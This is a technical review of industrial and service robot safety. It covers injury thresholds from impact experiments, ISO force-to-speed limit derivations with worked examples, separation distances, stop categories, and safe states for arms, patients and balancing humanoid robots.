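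In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) used two pendulums to study a hand that can recoil. One carried a pig's claw or foot, weighted to imitate a forearm or a whole arm. The other imitated a 3 to 9 kilogram robot with one of the three metal shapes at the front. The 720 impacts, at up to 2 metres per second, cut the skin 333 times, and 19 of them damaged a tendon or bone.

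Slower impacts cut the skin less often. The corner cut the skin in more than half of all impacts, but in 25 to 32 per cent of those below 1 metre per second. Below half a metre per second, the ridge and the sheet caused no cuts, and the corner caused them only with the heavier arm, in 17 per cent of cases. None of the impacts below 1 metre per second reached tendon or bone.

Sources differ on how much more a free hand can withstand than a clamped one. Thumm and colleagues write that critical skin injuries in free contact occur at 5 to 20 times the speed that causes them in clamping. Kirschner and colleagues report only that the masses and speeds that caused injury were more than twice as high in free contact. The energy limits that Thumm and colleagues use for the hand are 8 to 40 times higher for free contact than for clamping. Energy grows with the square of speed, so at equal mass this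 corresponds to 3 to 6 times the speed. The underlying data do not support assuming a factor of 20 in a design.

Both of these experiments used straight-on blows. In the 2026 study, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues added 1,080 glancing ones, half at 45 degrees to the surface and half at 70, where 90 would be straight on. Of the impacts at 45 degrees, 11 per cent cut or scraped the skin or damaged a tendon, as did 19 per cent of those at 70. Glancing blows took more than twice as much energy to cause injury as the straight-on blows in the earlier tests, so a limit that is safe for a straight-on blow to the hand should also be safe for a glancing one.

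The study gives energy thresholds for unbroken skin in glancing contact: 2.68 joules for the ridge, 1.10 for the sheet and 0.78 for the corner. The true threshold for the corner could be lower, because even the gentlest blow with it, from the lightest pendulum at the lowest speed, carried about 0.72 joules. The team calls for tests with less energy. Injury is also possible below the thresholds, since the team generally set them at the fifth percentile of the energies that caused it.

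No single energy threshold separates harmless impacts from harmful ones. At 70 degrees, the middle half of the harmless impacts carried 3.0 to 8.6 joules, and the middle half of those that required first aid carried 3.9 to 14.7 joules, so a 5-joule impact could fall in either group. Force was no better a guide, because the readings from these very short impacts showed no pattern the team could interpret.

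Pig tissue can show cuts and fractures but not pain, and it cannot reliably show bruises. Some of the dents the three studies counted as harmless might have been bruises on a living hand. The team expects human skin to be no tougher than a pig's, so if the thresholds are wrong for people, they are probably too high. Determining whether they are wrong would require tests on human tissue.

### People the limits leave out

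The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, as one might expect for a standard on industrial workplaces. Robots in homes and hospitals would also touch children, frail old people and patients. In these people, pain may not come before injury. A pressure that a healthy adult would not find painful might injure a person whose skin tears easily, and a person who has lost feeling in a hand might not notice the pressure. None of the experiments described above tested such people.

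In the car-window study, most fingers broke above 1,000 newtons but the weakest broke at 291, which gives some idea of how much individuals can differ. A force limit with a comfortable margin for a typical finger has a much smaller margin for one that weak.

The limits were never meant for patients or children, so people building care robots have no numbers to use. Some factory workers also have fragile skin or brittle bones. Applying the strictest limit, the one for the face, to the whole body adds a safety margin, but that limit still comes from healthy adults, and nobody knows whether the margin is large enough for a frail person.

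Pagliarani and colleagues take a third position, that every claim of safety should state the intended users, the task, the kinds of contact it permits and any assumptions about training or protective equipment. This position is the most defensible but also the hardest to carry out, because it requires evidence from each vulnerable group. For example, researchers could not ethically press a device against a premature infant until it caused pain, and the infant could not report the pain in words.

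Researchers have therefore studied injuries to children indirectly. Kirschner and colleagues cite a 2013 study that used car-accident data to estimate how mobile robots might injure children, and Zanella and colleagues mention measurements of the energy that infant skull bone absorbs before it breaks. Both concern severe injuries, so they could help to rule out a dangerous robot but cannot be used to determine how gently a robot must touch a child to avoid a bruise.

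### Whether the limits will change

ISO acknowledged in its 2016 document that the values rest on limited data and may change as new studies appear. The 2025 edition still kept them. ISO's robotics committee has a working group on biomechanical data and methods of validating contact between people and robots, which would be the natural group to prepare new values.

Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and more data would not settle that question. Kirschner and colleagues note that current standards count even a paper cut as unacceptable. They suggest this could change if the robotics community came to tolerate rare superficial cuts. Robots could then move faster around people's hands, but some workers would occasionally be cut.

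## From a force limit to a speed limit

When a robot arm hits someone, the force can peak within 10 milliseconds. An arm that brakes only after detecting contact is too late to reduce that first peak. Thumm and colleagues' test arm took up to 100 milliseconds to react, and they used this reaction only to limit the sustained pressing that follows. To limit the first peak, engineers have to limit the arm's speed before it touches anyone. ISO's rules for power and force limiting include a formula that converts the force limit for a body part into a speed limit. The formula can be derived in a few lines of mechanics, but some of its simplifications can make the permitted speed too high.

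### Two masses and a spring

The formula treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's reflected mass, m_R, is the mass a person would feel if a given point of the arm struck them in a given direction. The effective mass of the body part, m_H, includes a share of whatever moves with it. An average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but ISO counts it as 2 because part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils too. It counts a thigh as 75 kilograms, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull it away. The spring has stiffness k and represents the soft tissue at the point of contact.

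Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation step by step. The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The tissue compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, v*. If nothing else pushes on them in the meantime, their total momentum stays the same:

m_R · v = (m_R + m_H) · v*

At that moment the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is

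½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v², with μ = m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Physicists call μ the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy is now in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F² / 2k, so

½ μ v² = F² / 2k

Setting F to the highest permitted force, F_max, and solving for the speed gives the rule:

v_max = F_max / √(k · μ) = F_max / √( k · m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H) )

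Force and speed are proportional, so halving the force limit halves the permitted speed. Stiffness and mass matter less, because both are under the square root.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes ISO's own derivation, which treats the collision as fully inelastic, meaning that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Real collisions usually involve some bounce, but Zanella and colleagues show that this does not affect the rule, because the force is greatest when the tissue is most compressed, before any bounce.

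A more serious limitation is that v is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, and the robot controls only its own motion. Thumm and colleagues, like most researchers working on such limits, assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact. Without that assumption, a worker could exceed the limit by leaning quickly enough into a stationary robot arm.

### A robot arm and a face

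The Franka Panda is a seven-joint arm of the kind that could work at the assembly bench. Half the mass of its moving parts, ISO's estimate of the reflected mass, is 5.545 kilograms without a gripper or load. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce ISO's values for the face: a force limit of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. With these numbers,

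μ = 5.545 × 4.4 / 9.945 ≈ 2.45 kg

v_max = 65 / √(75,000 × 2.45) ≈ 0.15 m/s

At this speed the arm takes more than six seconds to travel a metre. In a collision, it would dent the tissue by just under a millimetre, and the force would peak after about 9 milliseconds.

The calculation changes if the person's head is against a wall. A head that cannot recoil behaves like an infinitely heavy one, so μ becomes equal to the robot's own mass:

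v_max = 65 / √(75,000 × 5.545) ≈ 0.10 m/s

A tool also counts towards the robot's mass. With a one-kilogram gripper, the limit for the trapped head falls from 0.101 to 0.093 metres per second.

These results conflict with ISO's energy limit of 0.11 joules for the face, which Thumm and colleagues use in their safety software, SARA shield. At the force limit of 65 newtons, the tissue stores only 0.028 joules, a quarter as much. Since energy grows with the square of force, 0.11 joules corresponds to about 130 newtons, twice the force limit.

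Whoever calculated the energy limits seems to have doubled the force limit for slow pressing for every body part, including the face. The limits of 1.6 joules for the chest and 1.5 joules for the upper arm also correspond to doubled forces. ISO allows twice the slow-pressing force in a brief blow to the chest or upper arm, but not to the face. The discrepancy matters because a limit of 0.11 joules would let the Panda hit a trapped face at 0.20 metres per second, compared with 0.10 at 0.028 joules. Until ISO resolves the discrepancy, 0.028 joules is the safer figure.

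### What a robot gains by knowing more

Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the Panda and twelve body regions. They placed the end of a simulated arm at points 5 centimetres apart throughout its workspace, always facing downwards, and calculated the reflected mass in 20 directions at each point. They compared the resulting limits with those from the constant mass of 5.545 kilograms. The table gives the limits in metres per second, converted from their percentages. "Free" means that the body part can recoil, and "varying mass" means an average over all postures and directions.

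| Body region | Free, varying mass | Free, constant mass | Trapped, varying mass | Trapped, constant mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Neck | 1.62 | 1.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Back and shoulders | 1.77 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Abdomen | 1.74 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Pelvis | 1.80 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
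| Upper arms and elbows | 1.68 | 1.24 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.69 | 1.32 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 | 1.99 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Thighs and knees | 1.54 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Lower legs | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

A robot with no information about the person is limited to 0.10 metres per second, because it might hit a trapped face. If it has data on its own reflected mass and can rule out hitting anything except a forearm that is free to recoil, it can move at 1.69 metres per second on average, about 17 times as fast. Zanella and colleagues put the gain at more than tenfold for the arms, torso and abdomen.

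For the forearm, most of this gain comes from information about the person. Knowing that the contact will be with a forearm and not a face raises the limit by a factor of 3.3. Ruling out trapping raises it by a further factor of 3.9, and replacing the constant mass with the varying one raises it by a factor of only 1.3. The mass matters more for heavy parts of the body, such as the chest.

The maximum speeds in the table are averages, so some postures require a lower limit. The figures for the hand also look too high. ISO's force limit for a hand is 140 newtons, or 280 for a brief blow. With the constant mass, the formula gives 1.39 metres per second for a free hand and 0.22 for a trapped one, compared with 1.99 and 0.31 in the table. Most of the other rows agree closely with the formula. For the worker's hand on the assembly bench, an engineer should therefore use 0.22 metres per second.

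### Half the moving mass

ISO lets installers estimate the robot's mass with a simple sum:

m_R = M / 2 + m_L

M is the mass of all the moving parts, and m_L is the mass of the tool and whatever it carries. The result is the same for every posture and direction, although a person would feel very different masses. The more exact value depends on the joint angles, q, and on the direction of the contact, u:

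m_u(q) = ( uᵀ · J(q) · M(q)⁻¹ · J(q)ᵀ · u )⁻¹

Here the matrix M(q) describes how strongly the arm's inertia resists acceleration at each joint, and the matrix J(q) relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. If someone pushes on that point with a force of one newton in direction u, Jᵀ converts the push into joint torques, M⁻¹ converts the torques into joint accelerations, and J converts these into an acceleration of the contact point. The expression in brackets is the part of this acceleration that lies along u. Mass is force divided by acceleration, so the inverse of the expression is the mass the person feels.

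The simple sum can overestimate or underestimate the mass a person feels in a collision. For a uniform 3-kilogram rod hinged at one end, it gives 1.5 kilograms at every point. A person struck sideways by the free end feels only 1 kilogram, so the estimate is cautious there. A person struck by the middle feels 4 kilograms, so the estimate is too low. That error is harmless for the rod, because its middle moves only half as fast as its end, but on a seven-joint arm the elbow can move faster than the gripper.

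Zanella and colleagues cite experiments by Kirschner and colleagues in which ISO's estimate was often too cautious but missed hazards in certain postures. When Zanella and colleagues did their own calculations for the Panda, a constant mass generally led to lower speeds than a varying mass. The constant mass is therefore a reasonable default for that arm, but not a proven upper bound.

Designers can also make the arm safer by lowering its reflected mass. An arm with a spare joint can hold the gripper in the same position in several postures, so its controller can select one that puts less mass behind a likely collision. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi instead use the motors to make the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, and they report higher permitted speeds in simulations. This can soften the first blow only if the controller changes the arm's response within the few milliseconds before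 the force peaks.

In 2012, Haddadin and colleagues introduced the safe motion unit, which uses the robot's reflected mass and a database of injuries, instead of the spring model, to find the highest acceptable speed. The controller repeats this calculation in every control cycle and slows the arm to that speed. Thumm and colleagues object that the method requires knowing the exact direction of a contact before it happens, and that it treats the person as stationary. Steinecker and colleagues later proposed averaging the reflected mass over all directions, but an average cannot guarantee safety in the worst direction.

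Limiting the arm's kinetic energy avoids the problem of direction, because an impact cannot transfer more kinetic energy than the arm has. However, as Zanella and colleagues point out, comparing all of this energy with what the tissue can absorb amounts to treating every body part as trapped. The robot then moves more slowly than it needs to when people are free to recoil.

### One spring for living tissue

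The stiffness of human tissue depends on how far and how fast it is compressed. Behrens and Zimmermann (2022), in *Bestimmung biomechanischer Korridore zur Bewertung von mechanischen Gefährdungen*, a German report on how body parts respond to impacts, used data from volunteer studies to plot force against the depth of the dent at 24 places on the body. The tissue typically gave way easily at first and then stiffened, so they needed two straight lines to approximate each curve. Slow clamping produced flatter curves than impacts did, which means that tissue is stiffer in a fast collision.

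The soft start absorbs a little extra energy, so modelling the tissue as a single spring with its later, higher stiffness would err on the side of caution. But ISO's springs may not have that stiffness. According to Behrens and Zimmermann, the values came from a literature survey and had never been tested experimentally. If a body part is twice as stiff as ISO's value, a collision at the permitted speed produces 41 per cent more force than intended.

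Replacing only the force limits would not solve this. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that testing robots against new limits with the old stiffness values would give wrong results and could endanger workers. The stiffness also affects tests on finished installations, where the robot hits a measuring device with a spring inside. IFA, the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, provides a table for converting the measured forces, because the spring can differ in stiffness from the body part it represents.

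### The size of the contact

A broad pad spreads force over more skin than a narrow edge, so it should be able to hit a person harder without hurting them. Zanella and colleagues express this as F_max = A · p_max, where F_max is the force limit, A is the contact area and p_max is the pressure limit. They interpret ISO's force limits as assuming a contact area of at most 1 square centimetre, and conclude that a robot with a contact area of 2 square centimetres could move twice as fast.

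That conclusion is too generous according to Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report on pain experiments for the German accident insurers. In the model they use, the permitted force rises with the area only up to a certain size and then stays constant:

F(A) = p_max · A for small areas, and F(A) = F_max for larger ones

ISO's force limits do not change with contact area. If a hand could tolerate 70 newtons per square centimetre, it would reach its limit of 140 newtons at 2 square centimetres, and a larger pad would not allow more force.

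The experiments at least support the idea that the force needed to cause pain grows more slowly than the contact area. Behrens and Pliske hit volunteers with an aluminium block 14 millimetres square with rounded edges, and with a foam disc 30 millimetres across, which has 3.6 times the area. On the back of the weaker hand, three quarters of the pain thresholds were no higher than 114 newtons with the block and 253 with the disc, which is 2.2 times as much. On the forearm muscle, the ratio was only 1.5. The foam also spread the load more evenly than the metal, so these ratios probably overstate the effect of area alone.

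A larger object also meets more resistance from the tissue. Behrens and Zimmermann describe a 2019 study with blocks of different sizes, in which pain began when the tissue was dented to a similar depth, but at different forces. If doubling the area doubled both the permitted force and the stiffness, the permitted speed would rise by only 41 per cent. An installer can avoid relying on any of these estimates by calculating one speed from the force limit and another from the pressure limit, then using the lower one.

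### Treating a trapped hand as free

Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO does not change the masses in the formula when a body part is trapped. This hardly matters for the chest, because its effective mass is 40 kilograms and it recoils little from a light robot arm even when free to move. The permitted speed for a trapped chest is only about 7 per cent too high.

A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, so a free hand moves out of the way almost at once. This recoil accounts for most of the speed that the formula permits. With the slow-pressing limit of 140 newtons, the formula allows the Panda to move at 0.69 metres per second. A hand flat on the bench cannot recoil, and the same speed produces a peak force of almost 450 newtons. The correct limit for the trapped hand is 0.22 metres per second, less than a third of the limit for the free hand. Zanella and colleagues recommend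 using the formula for a trapped body part wherever trapping is possible.

Even the corrected formula covers only the energy the arm brings into the collision. The derivation leaves out the motors, which can keep pushing after the arm has stopped, so sustained contact needs a separate limit.

### The fixed limit of 250 millimetres per second

Many installers rely on the "reduced speed" of 250 millimetres per second instead of calculating a speed. Thumm and colleagues criticise the assumption that any contact below this speed is safe.

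ISO's own formula contradicts this assumption. At 250 millimetres per second, the Panda would hit a free face with about 107 newtons and a trapped one with about 161, both above the limit of 65. A trapped hand would also receive 161 newtons, which is acceptable for the first half-second but too much for sustained pressing.

Heavier arms have to move more slowly to stay within the same force limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applied the formula to two common collaborative robots, using a limit of 280 newtons and the stiffness of a hand. The KUKA iiwa could move at up to 0.32 metres per second and the larger UR10e at up to 0.26, just above the fixed limit of 0.25. These speeds are consistent with a trapped hand and robot masses of about 10 and 15 kilograms. At 0.25 metres per second, a robot heavier than roughly 17 kilograms would exceed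 280 newtons, and a 50-kilogram robot would reach about 480.

Sharp tools require even lower speeds. For an arm with the Panda's constant mass, Thumm and colleagues' clamping limits correspond to speeds of 0.20 metres per second for the edge of a metal sheet, 0.13 for a ridge and 0.08 for a corner.

The fixed limit often slows a light arm with blunt surfaces unnecessarily. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and assembling parts, then simulated an arm working beside them. At the fixed limit, the arm completed 38.5 per cent of the path that an unrestricted arm would have covered in the same time. With a version of Haddadin and colleagues' method, adapted to energy limits for trapped body parts, it completed 83 per cent. The fixed limit is also less safe for faces, heavy arms and sharp tools.

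### The case for simple rules

Even so, simple limits have practical advantages. Zanella and colleagues write that most industrial installations do not track people, partly because the technology is not yet reliable enough and partly because many small companies prefer something cheaper and simpler. A fixed speed limit needs no camera. An inspector can check it with a calculator, using the mass of the arm and tool and the most sensitive body part the arm could reach. The limit also stays valid when the worker turns around or a colleague walks up to the bench.

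When a robot adjusts its speed to the body part, its safety also depends on the camera, the tracking software and the model of the arm, and a mistake in any of them can raise the permitted speed. If the software mistook a face for a free forearm, the Panda might move at 1.69 metres per second where the limit was 0.22, and the force would be roughly eight times too high.

Simple rules are safe only if they cover the worst case. This means using the formula for a trapped body part, a constant reflected mass that is high enough for every posture, and a separate limit for sharp tools. For the Panda with blunt surfaces, this constant mass gives a speed limit of about 0.10 metres per second.

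An installer can sometimes raise this limit without adding a camera by changing the layout. If the arm stays below the height of the worker's face and a barrier prevents the worker from leaning into its path, the limit for a trapped hand, which is about twice as high, applies instead. Keeping the path away from the table top and other hard surfaces, for example by moving the tray on the assembly bench, would also rule out trapping.

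## When stopping is safe and when it is not

The speed limits for power and force limiting account for the possibility that the robot will hit someone. Speed and separation monitoring instead requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* describes the underlying assumption that a moving robot is hazardous and a stationary one is safe. This is nearly always true of an arm that is bolted to a bench, holding nothing, with nobody touching it. It can be false when the arm is pressing on a person or holding something up, or when the robot needs power to stay upright.

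### Why guarantees rest on standstill

A safe state is a condition in which a robot can remain indefinitely without causing harm. For most machines this is standstill. Having a safe state greatly reduces what the control software has to predict, because the software only has to show that the robot can take the next step and still stop in time, rather than that everything it might do for the rest of the shift is harmless. If the software repeats this check before every step, the robot always has a fail-safe trajectory.

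Beckert and colleagues write the condition for an arm in a form that applies at every time t:

R(t) ∩ H(t) = ∅ or q̇(t) = 0

The condition requires the arm's joint speeds, q̇(t), to be zero whenever the space the arm occupies, R(t), overlaps the space a person could have reached by then at 1.6 metres per second, H(t). A proof that the arm meets this condition protects the person only if people move no faster than assumed and a stationary arm does no harm.

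### The distance needed to stop in time

Installers apply the same idea by calculating a protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes ISO's definition, the "shortest permissible distance" between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce the formula from ISO's 2016 document:

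S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a body part can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

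A light curtain is a row of light beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts it. Its allowance, C, depends on d, the thickness of the thinnest object the curtain can detect: C = 8(d − 14), with both lengths in millimetres. A curtain that detects a 14-millimetre finger needs no allowance, and one that detects only objects of 30 millimetres or more needs 128 millimetres.

Suppose the arm on the assembly bench moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, and it travels 0.15 metres while braking. With an intrusion distance of 0.10 metres and a total measurement error of 0.05 metres,

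S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m

S_r = 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

S_p = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.04 m

The person's movement makes up more than 60 per cent of the total distance. A faster reaction therefore helps more than a better position sensor, since removing the whole 0.1-second delay would save 26 centimetres.

Slowing the robot helps too, but only up to a point. The table assumes that the arm brakes equally hard at every speed.

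| Robot speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Intrusion and errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 1.04 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.15 m | 0.64 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.15 m | 0.46 m |
| Barely moving | 0.16 m | 0 m | 0.15 m | 0.31 m |

Even a barely moving arm has to stay 31 centimetres from the worker, so the arm on the assembly bench could never carry a bracket over the worker's resting hand. To offer a bracket, it would have to stop, wait for the worker to reach for it, and stay still until the worker had leaned back.

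Published figures for real equipment are similar. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a much lower figure, 0.236 metres, for an arm that moves at 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100. That figure leaves out the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. It also assumes a braking distance of 50 millimetres, although an arm that brakes steadily from that speed in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres. With the longer braking distance, the total is 0.44 metres.

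Thumm and colleagues report that robots can keep working about 0.2 metres from a person if sensors track the person continuously. This is still too far for a handover. Sensors on the arm itself can detect people too late. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe a commercial sensing skin that detects an obstacle only at 2 to 5 centimetres, and a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 5 centimetres in about 30 milliseconds.

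Most factories use simpler arrangements, which take up more room. In the common version that *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes, the robot runs at full speed while the person is in an outer zone, slows down when they enter a middle zone and stops when they enter an inner one. The work cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a laser scanner and reduce the speed gradually. Between the inner boundary d₀ and the outer boundary d₁, the robot runs at a fraction

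s(d) = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

of its normal speed, where d is the distance to the nearest person. If d₀ is 1.04 metres and d₁ is 2.04, a person 1.10 metres away slows the arm to 6 per cent of its normal speed, although an arm that slow needs only about 35 centimetres.

Himmelsbach and colleagues note that monitored zones often reach into the aisles, where the robot stops for a delivery vehicle as it would for a worker. They propose letting vehicles come closer before the robot stops, using thermal cameras that detected people up to 4 metres away. But clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal, and if the system classified a well-covered worker as a vehicle, the robot would stop too late.

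### How fast people approach

The speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a hazard to place light curtains and other safeguards. *Effectiveness of safeguards using safety distances*, a guide from the German safety equipment maker Pilz, gives it as the standard's walking speed and lists 2.0 metres per second for hands. Using the hand speed increases the distance in the example from 1.04 to 1.20 metres.

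In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses 1.6 metres per second for hands as well. In *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, Garnett, Davis and colleagues trace this figure to a 1935 study of five men who all started with their hands in the same position. They repeated the measurement with 60 students to estimate the 95th percentile, a speed that one person in twenty could exceed even if the estimate were perfect.

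Beckert and colleagues found that people making extreme movements can move faster than the 1.6 metres per second used in their stationary condition, so they added a second check based on a model of all the movements that researchers had found in people working near robots. Under this check, if a person moves unexpectedly fast, the arm may still be moving at contact, but only below a preset speed, so the check protects the person only from a fast collision.

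The current edition of ISO 13855, published in 2024, does not cover people who run, jump or fall. A worker who trips towards the arm at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds of the example, almost twice the allowance. The new edition adds a calculation for mobile machines when a person's direction of approach is unknown, according to the list of changes in BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024), the British version. This matters for walking robots because the hazard can move towards the person.

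### Cutting the power or keeping it on

"Stopping" can mean three different things. EN 60204-1, the European standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- In a category 0 stop, the power goes off at once and the machine coasts or brakes to a halt.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt, and then the power goes off.
- In a category 2 stop, the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt and the power stays on.

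Traditional machine safety relies heavily on cutting power, because most machines are harmless without it and need no working software to stay that way. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call such machines "fail-passive". The Siemens researchers cite one of their company's emergency-stop designs, in which either of two heavy-duty switches can cut power to the motors. Together the switches have about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 80,000 years of continuous use. Engineers can calculate this rate from test data on the switches, but they have no comparable way to calculate one for a safe state that depends on working motors and complex software.

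### Pinned hands and sagging arms

An arm that has stopped on top of the worker's hand satisfies Beckert and colleagues' condition because its joint speeds are zero, but the hand is still trapped. How hard the arm pushes depends on the type of stop. If the controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and its target position is 7 centimetres below the hand, a stop that only freezes the target leaves the arm pushing with 140 newtons. If brakes lock the joints instead, the motors stop pushing, but the hand stays compressed between the gripper and the table.

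The safe state for a pinned hand is one without contact force, so the arm has to yield or retract. To yield, it can stop holding its position and support only its own weight, so that the worker can push it away. To retract, it only has to move a short distance. ISO gives the stiffness of a hand as 75 newtons per millimetre, so a force of 140 newtons compresses the tissue by about 2 millimetres. The arm has to back off by at least that much, plus whatever its own joints and gripper have flexed. A long retreat would be riskier, since the robot's elbow could trap someone on the other side.

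Ordinary stop rules can prevent this release. After an emergency stop, the machine must not restart until someone resets it, which protects people who are clearing a fault. But a worker with a pinned hand may be unable to reach the reset button, and a locked arm will not release the hand. A designer who wants the arm to retract has to make retraction part of the stop and ensure that the arm can distinguish a trapped hand from a person leaning on it.

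An arm that sags when its power goes off needs to hold its position instead. Many arms have spring-applied brakes that begin to close when the current stops, but they take a moment to grip. An unsupported weight falls about 12 millimetres in 50 milliseconds and 49 millimetres in 100. ISO 13855 does not cover such falls, so a correctly calculated separation distance does not account for an arm dropping onto someone reaching underneath. In a category 1 stop, the motors can support the arm until the brakes have closed, unless the power has failed completely.

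Holding and yielding can also both be unsafe. If the arm has sagged onto someone's hand, cutting the power locks the brakes and keeps the hand pinned, while releasing the brakes without motor power puts the arm's full weight on the hand. The arm then needs power to lift itself, or a way for a colleague to lift it manually.

### Patients and tools inside the body

A robot lifting a patient out of bed must not let go, so it must first respond to a fault by holding on. But a patient cannot hang in a sling or in a robot's arms indefinitely, because the pressure on their skin continues and they may faint or struggle to breathe. Holding is therefore only an interim state, and the safe state is the patient lying or sitting on something that supports them without the robot. The robot needs either enough reserve power to lower the patient slowly or a mechanism that a carer can work by hand.

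Stopping a robot can cause harm when its tool is inside a patient's body. Suppose a robot is holding a needle in a patient's chest when a fault occurs. If the arm locks, the tissue still moves around the needle with every breath, and a cough could tear the tissue. If the arm retracts, it may pull the needle out of a blood vessel and cause bleeding. Letting the needle move with the tissue avoids both dangers for a while, as long as the arm's weight does not rest on the needle.

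The right response depends on the stage of the procedure. Before the needle enters the skin, the robot can retract. Once the needle is inside, the robot may have to yield until a surgeon decides whether to withdraw it. A stop button with one fixed response cannot cover both situations. ISO 10218 does not apply here because it excludes medical and healthcare robots.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

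A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if the power goes off while it is walking. A 50-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases about 245 joules. Only part of this would reach a person underneath, but ISO's limit for a blow to the chest is 1.6 joules. Ding and colleagues therefore treat balanced standing as the safe state, which requires the robot's power, sensors and balancing software to keep working.

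One team tested how far existing safety equipment can control a humanoid robot. The robot, a Unitree G1, moved small cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain across the open side. If someone crossed the curtain, a certified safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to stop and stand. The team could evaluate the curtain and the controller with established methods, but not the robot's response, because its onboard computer had no safety rating and nobody had established how often its balancing software fails.

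The robot is also slow to stop. Its legs alone took between 0.3 and 1 second. Stopping too abruptly can knock it over, and if one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds for a wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the system allows delays of up to 192 milliseconds, which raises the total to almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time, more than the depth of the work area, and the robot may be walking towards them.

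The team cut the wireless connection in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). The test covered only a lost connection, not a fault in the balancing software.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, ask from which states a humanoid can still stop safely. Their target is a standing posture with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. They define

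V(x) = P(the robot reaches the posture in time, without a fall or forbidden collision | the stop begins in state x)

State x counts as stoppable if V(x), the probability that the robot can stop safely from x, is at least α, a threshold the engineer chooses. This probability depends on the robot's posture and movement, whereas the usual premise is that the robot can always stop. The probability also depends on the stopping routine, so a state from which one routine would fail may be safe with a better one. Sun and colleagues estimate the probability with a neural network trained in simulation, and Ding and colleagues note that such an estimate is not a certifiable failure rate.

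Another drawback of standing as a safe state is that the robot can do it only until its battery runs out. Sitting or kneeling is better if the robot can rest in that position without power, and it also leaves the robot less far to fall. But the robot has to keep its balance on the way down, so reaching even this safe state depends on the software for a second or so.

### The draft standard for robots that balance

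ISO is writing a standard for this type of machine, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO/CD 25785-1). It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, regardless of how many legs or wheels they have. The scope thus acknowledges that switching off such a robot can be dangerous. ISO intends the standard to cover all significant hazards of these robots in normal use and foreseeable misuse, but the scope does not specify whether the safe state should be standing, sitting or something else.

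The draft applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, so the draft would not cover a humanoid that a person steers remotely the whole time. A second part, on installing these robots for a particular application, is to follow.

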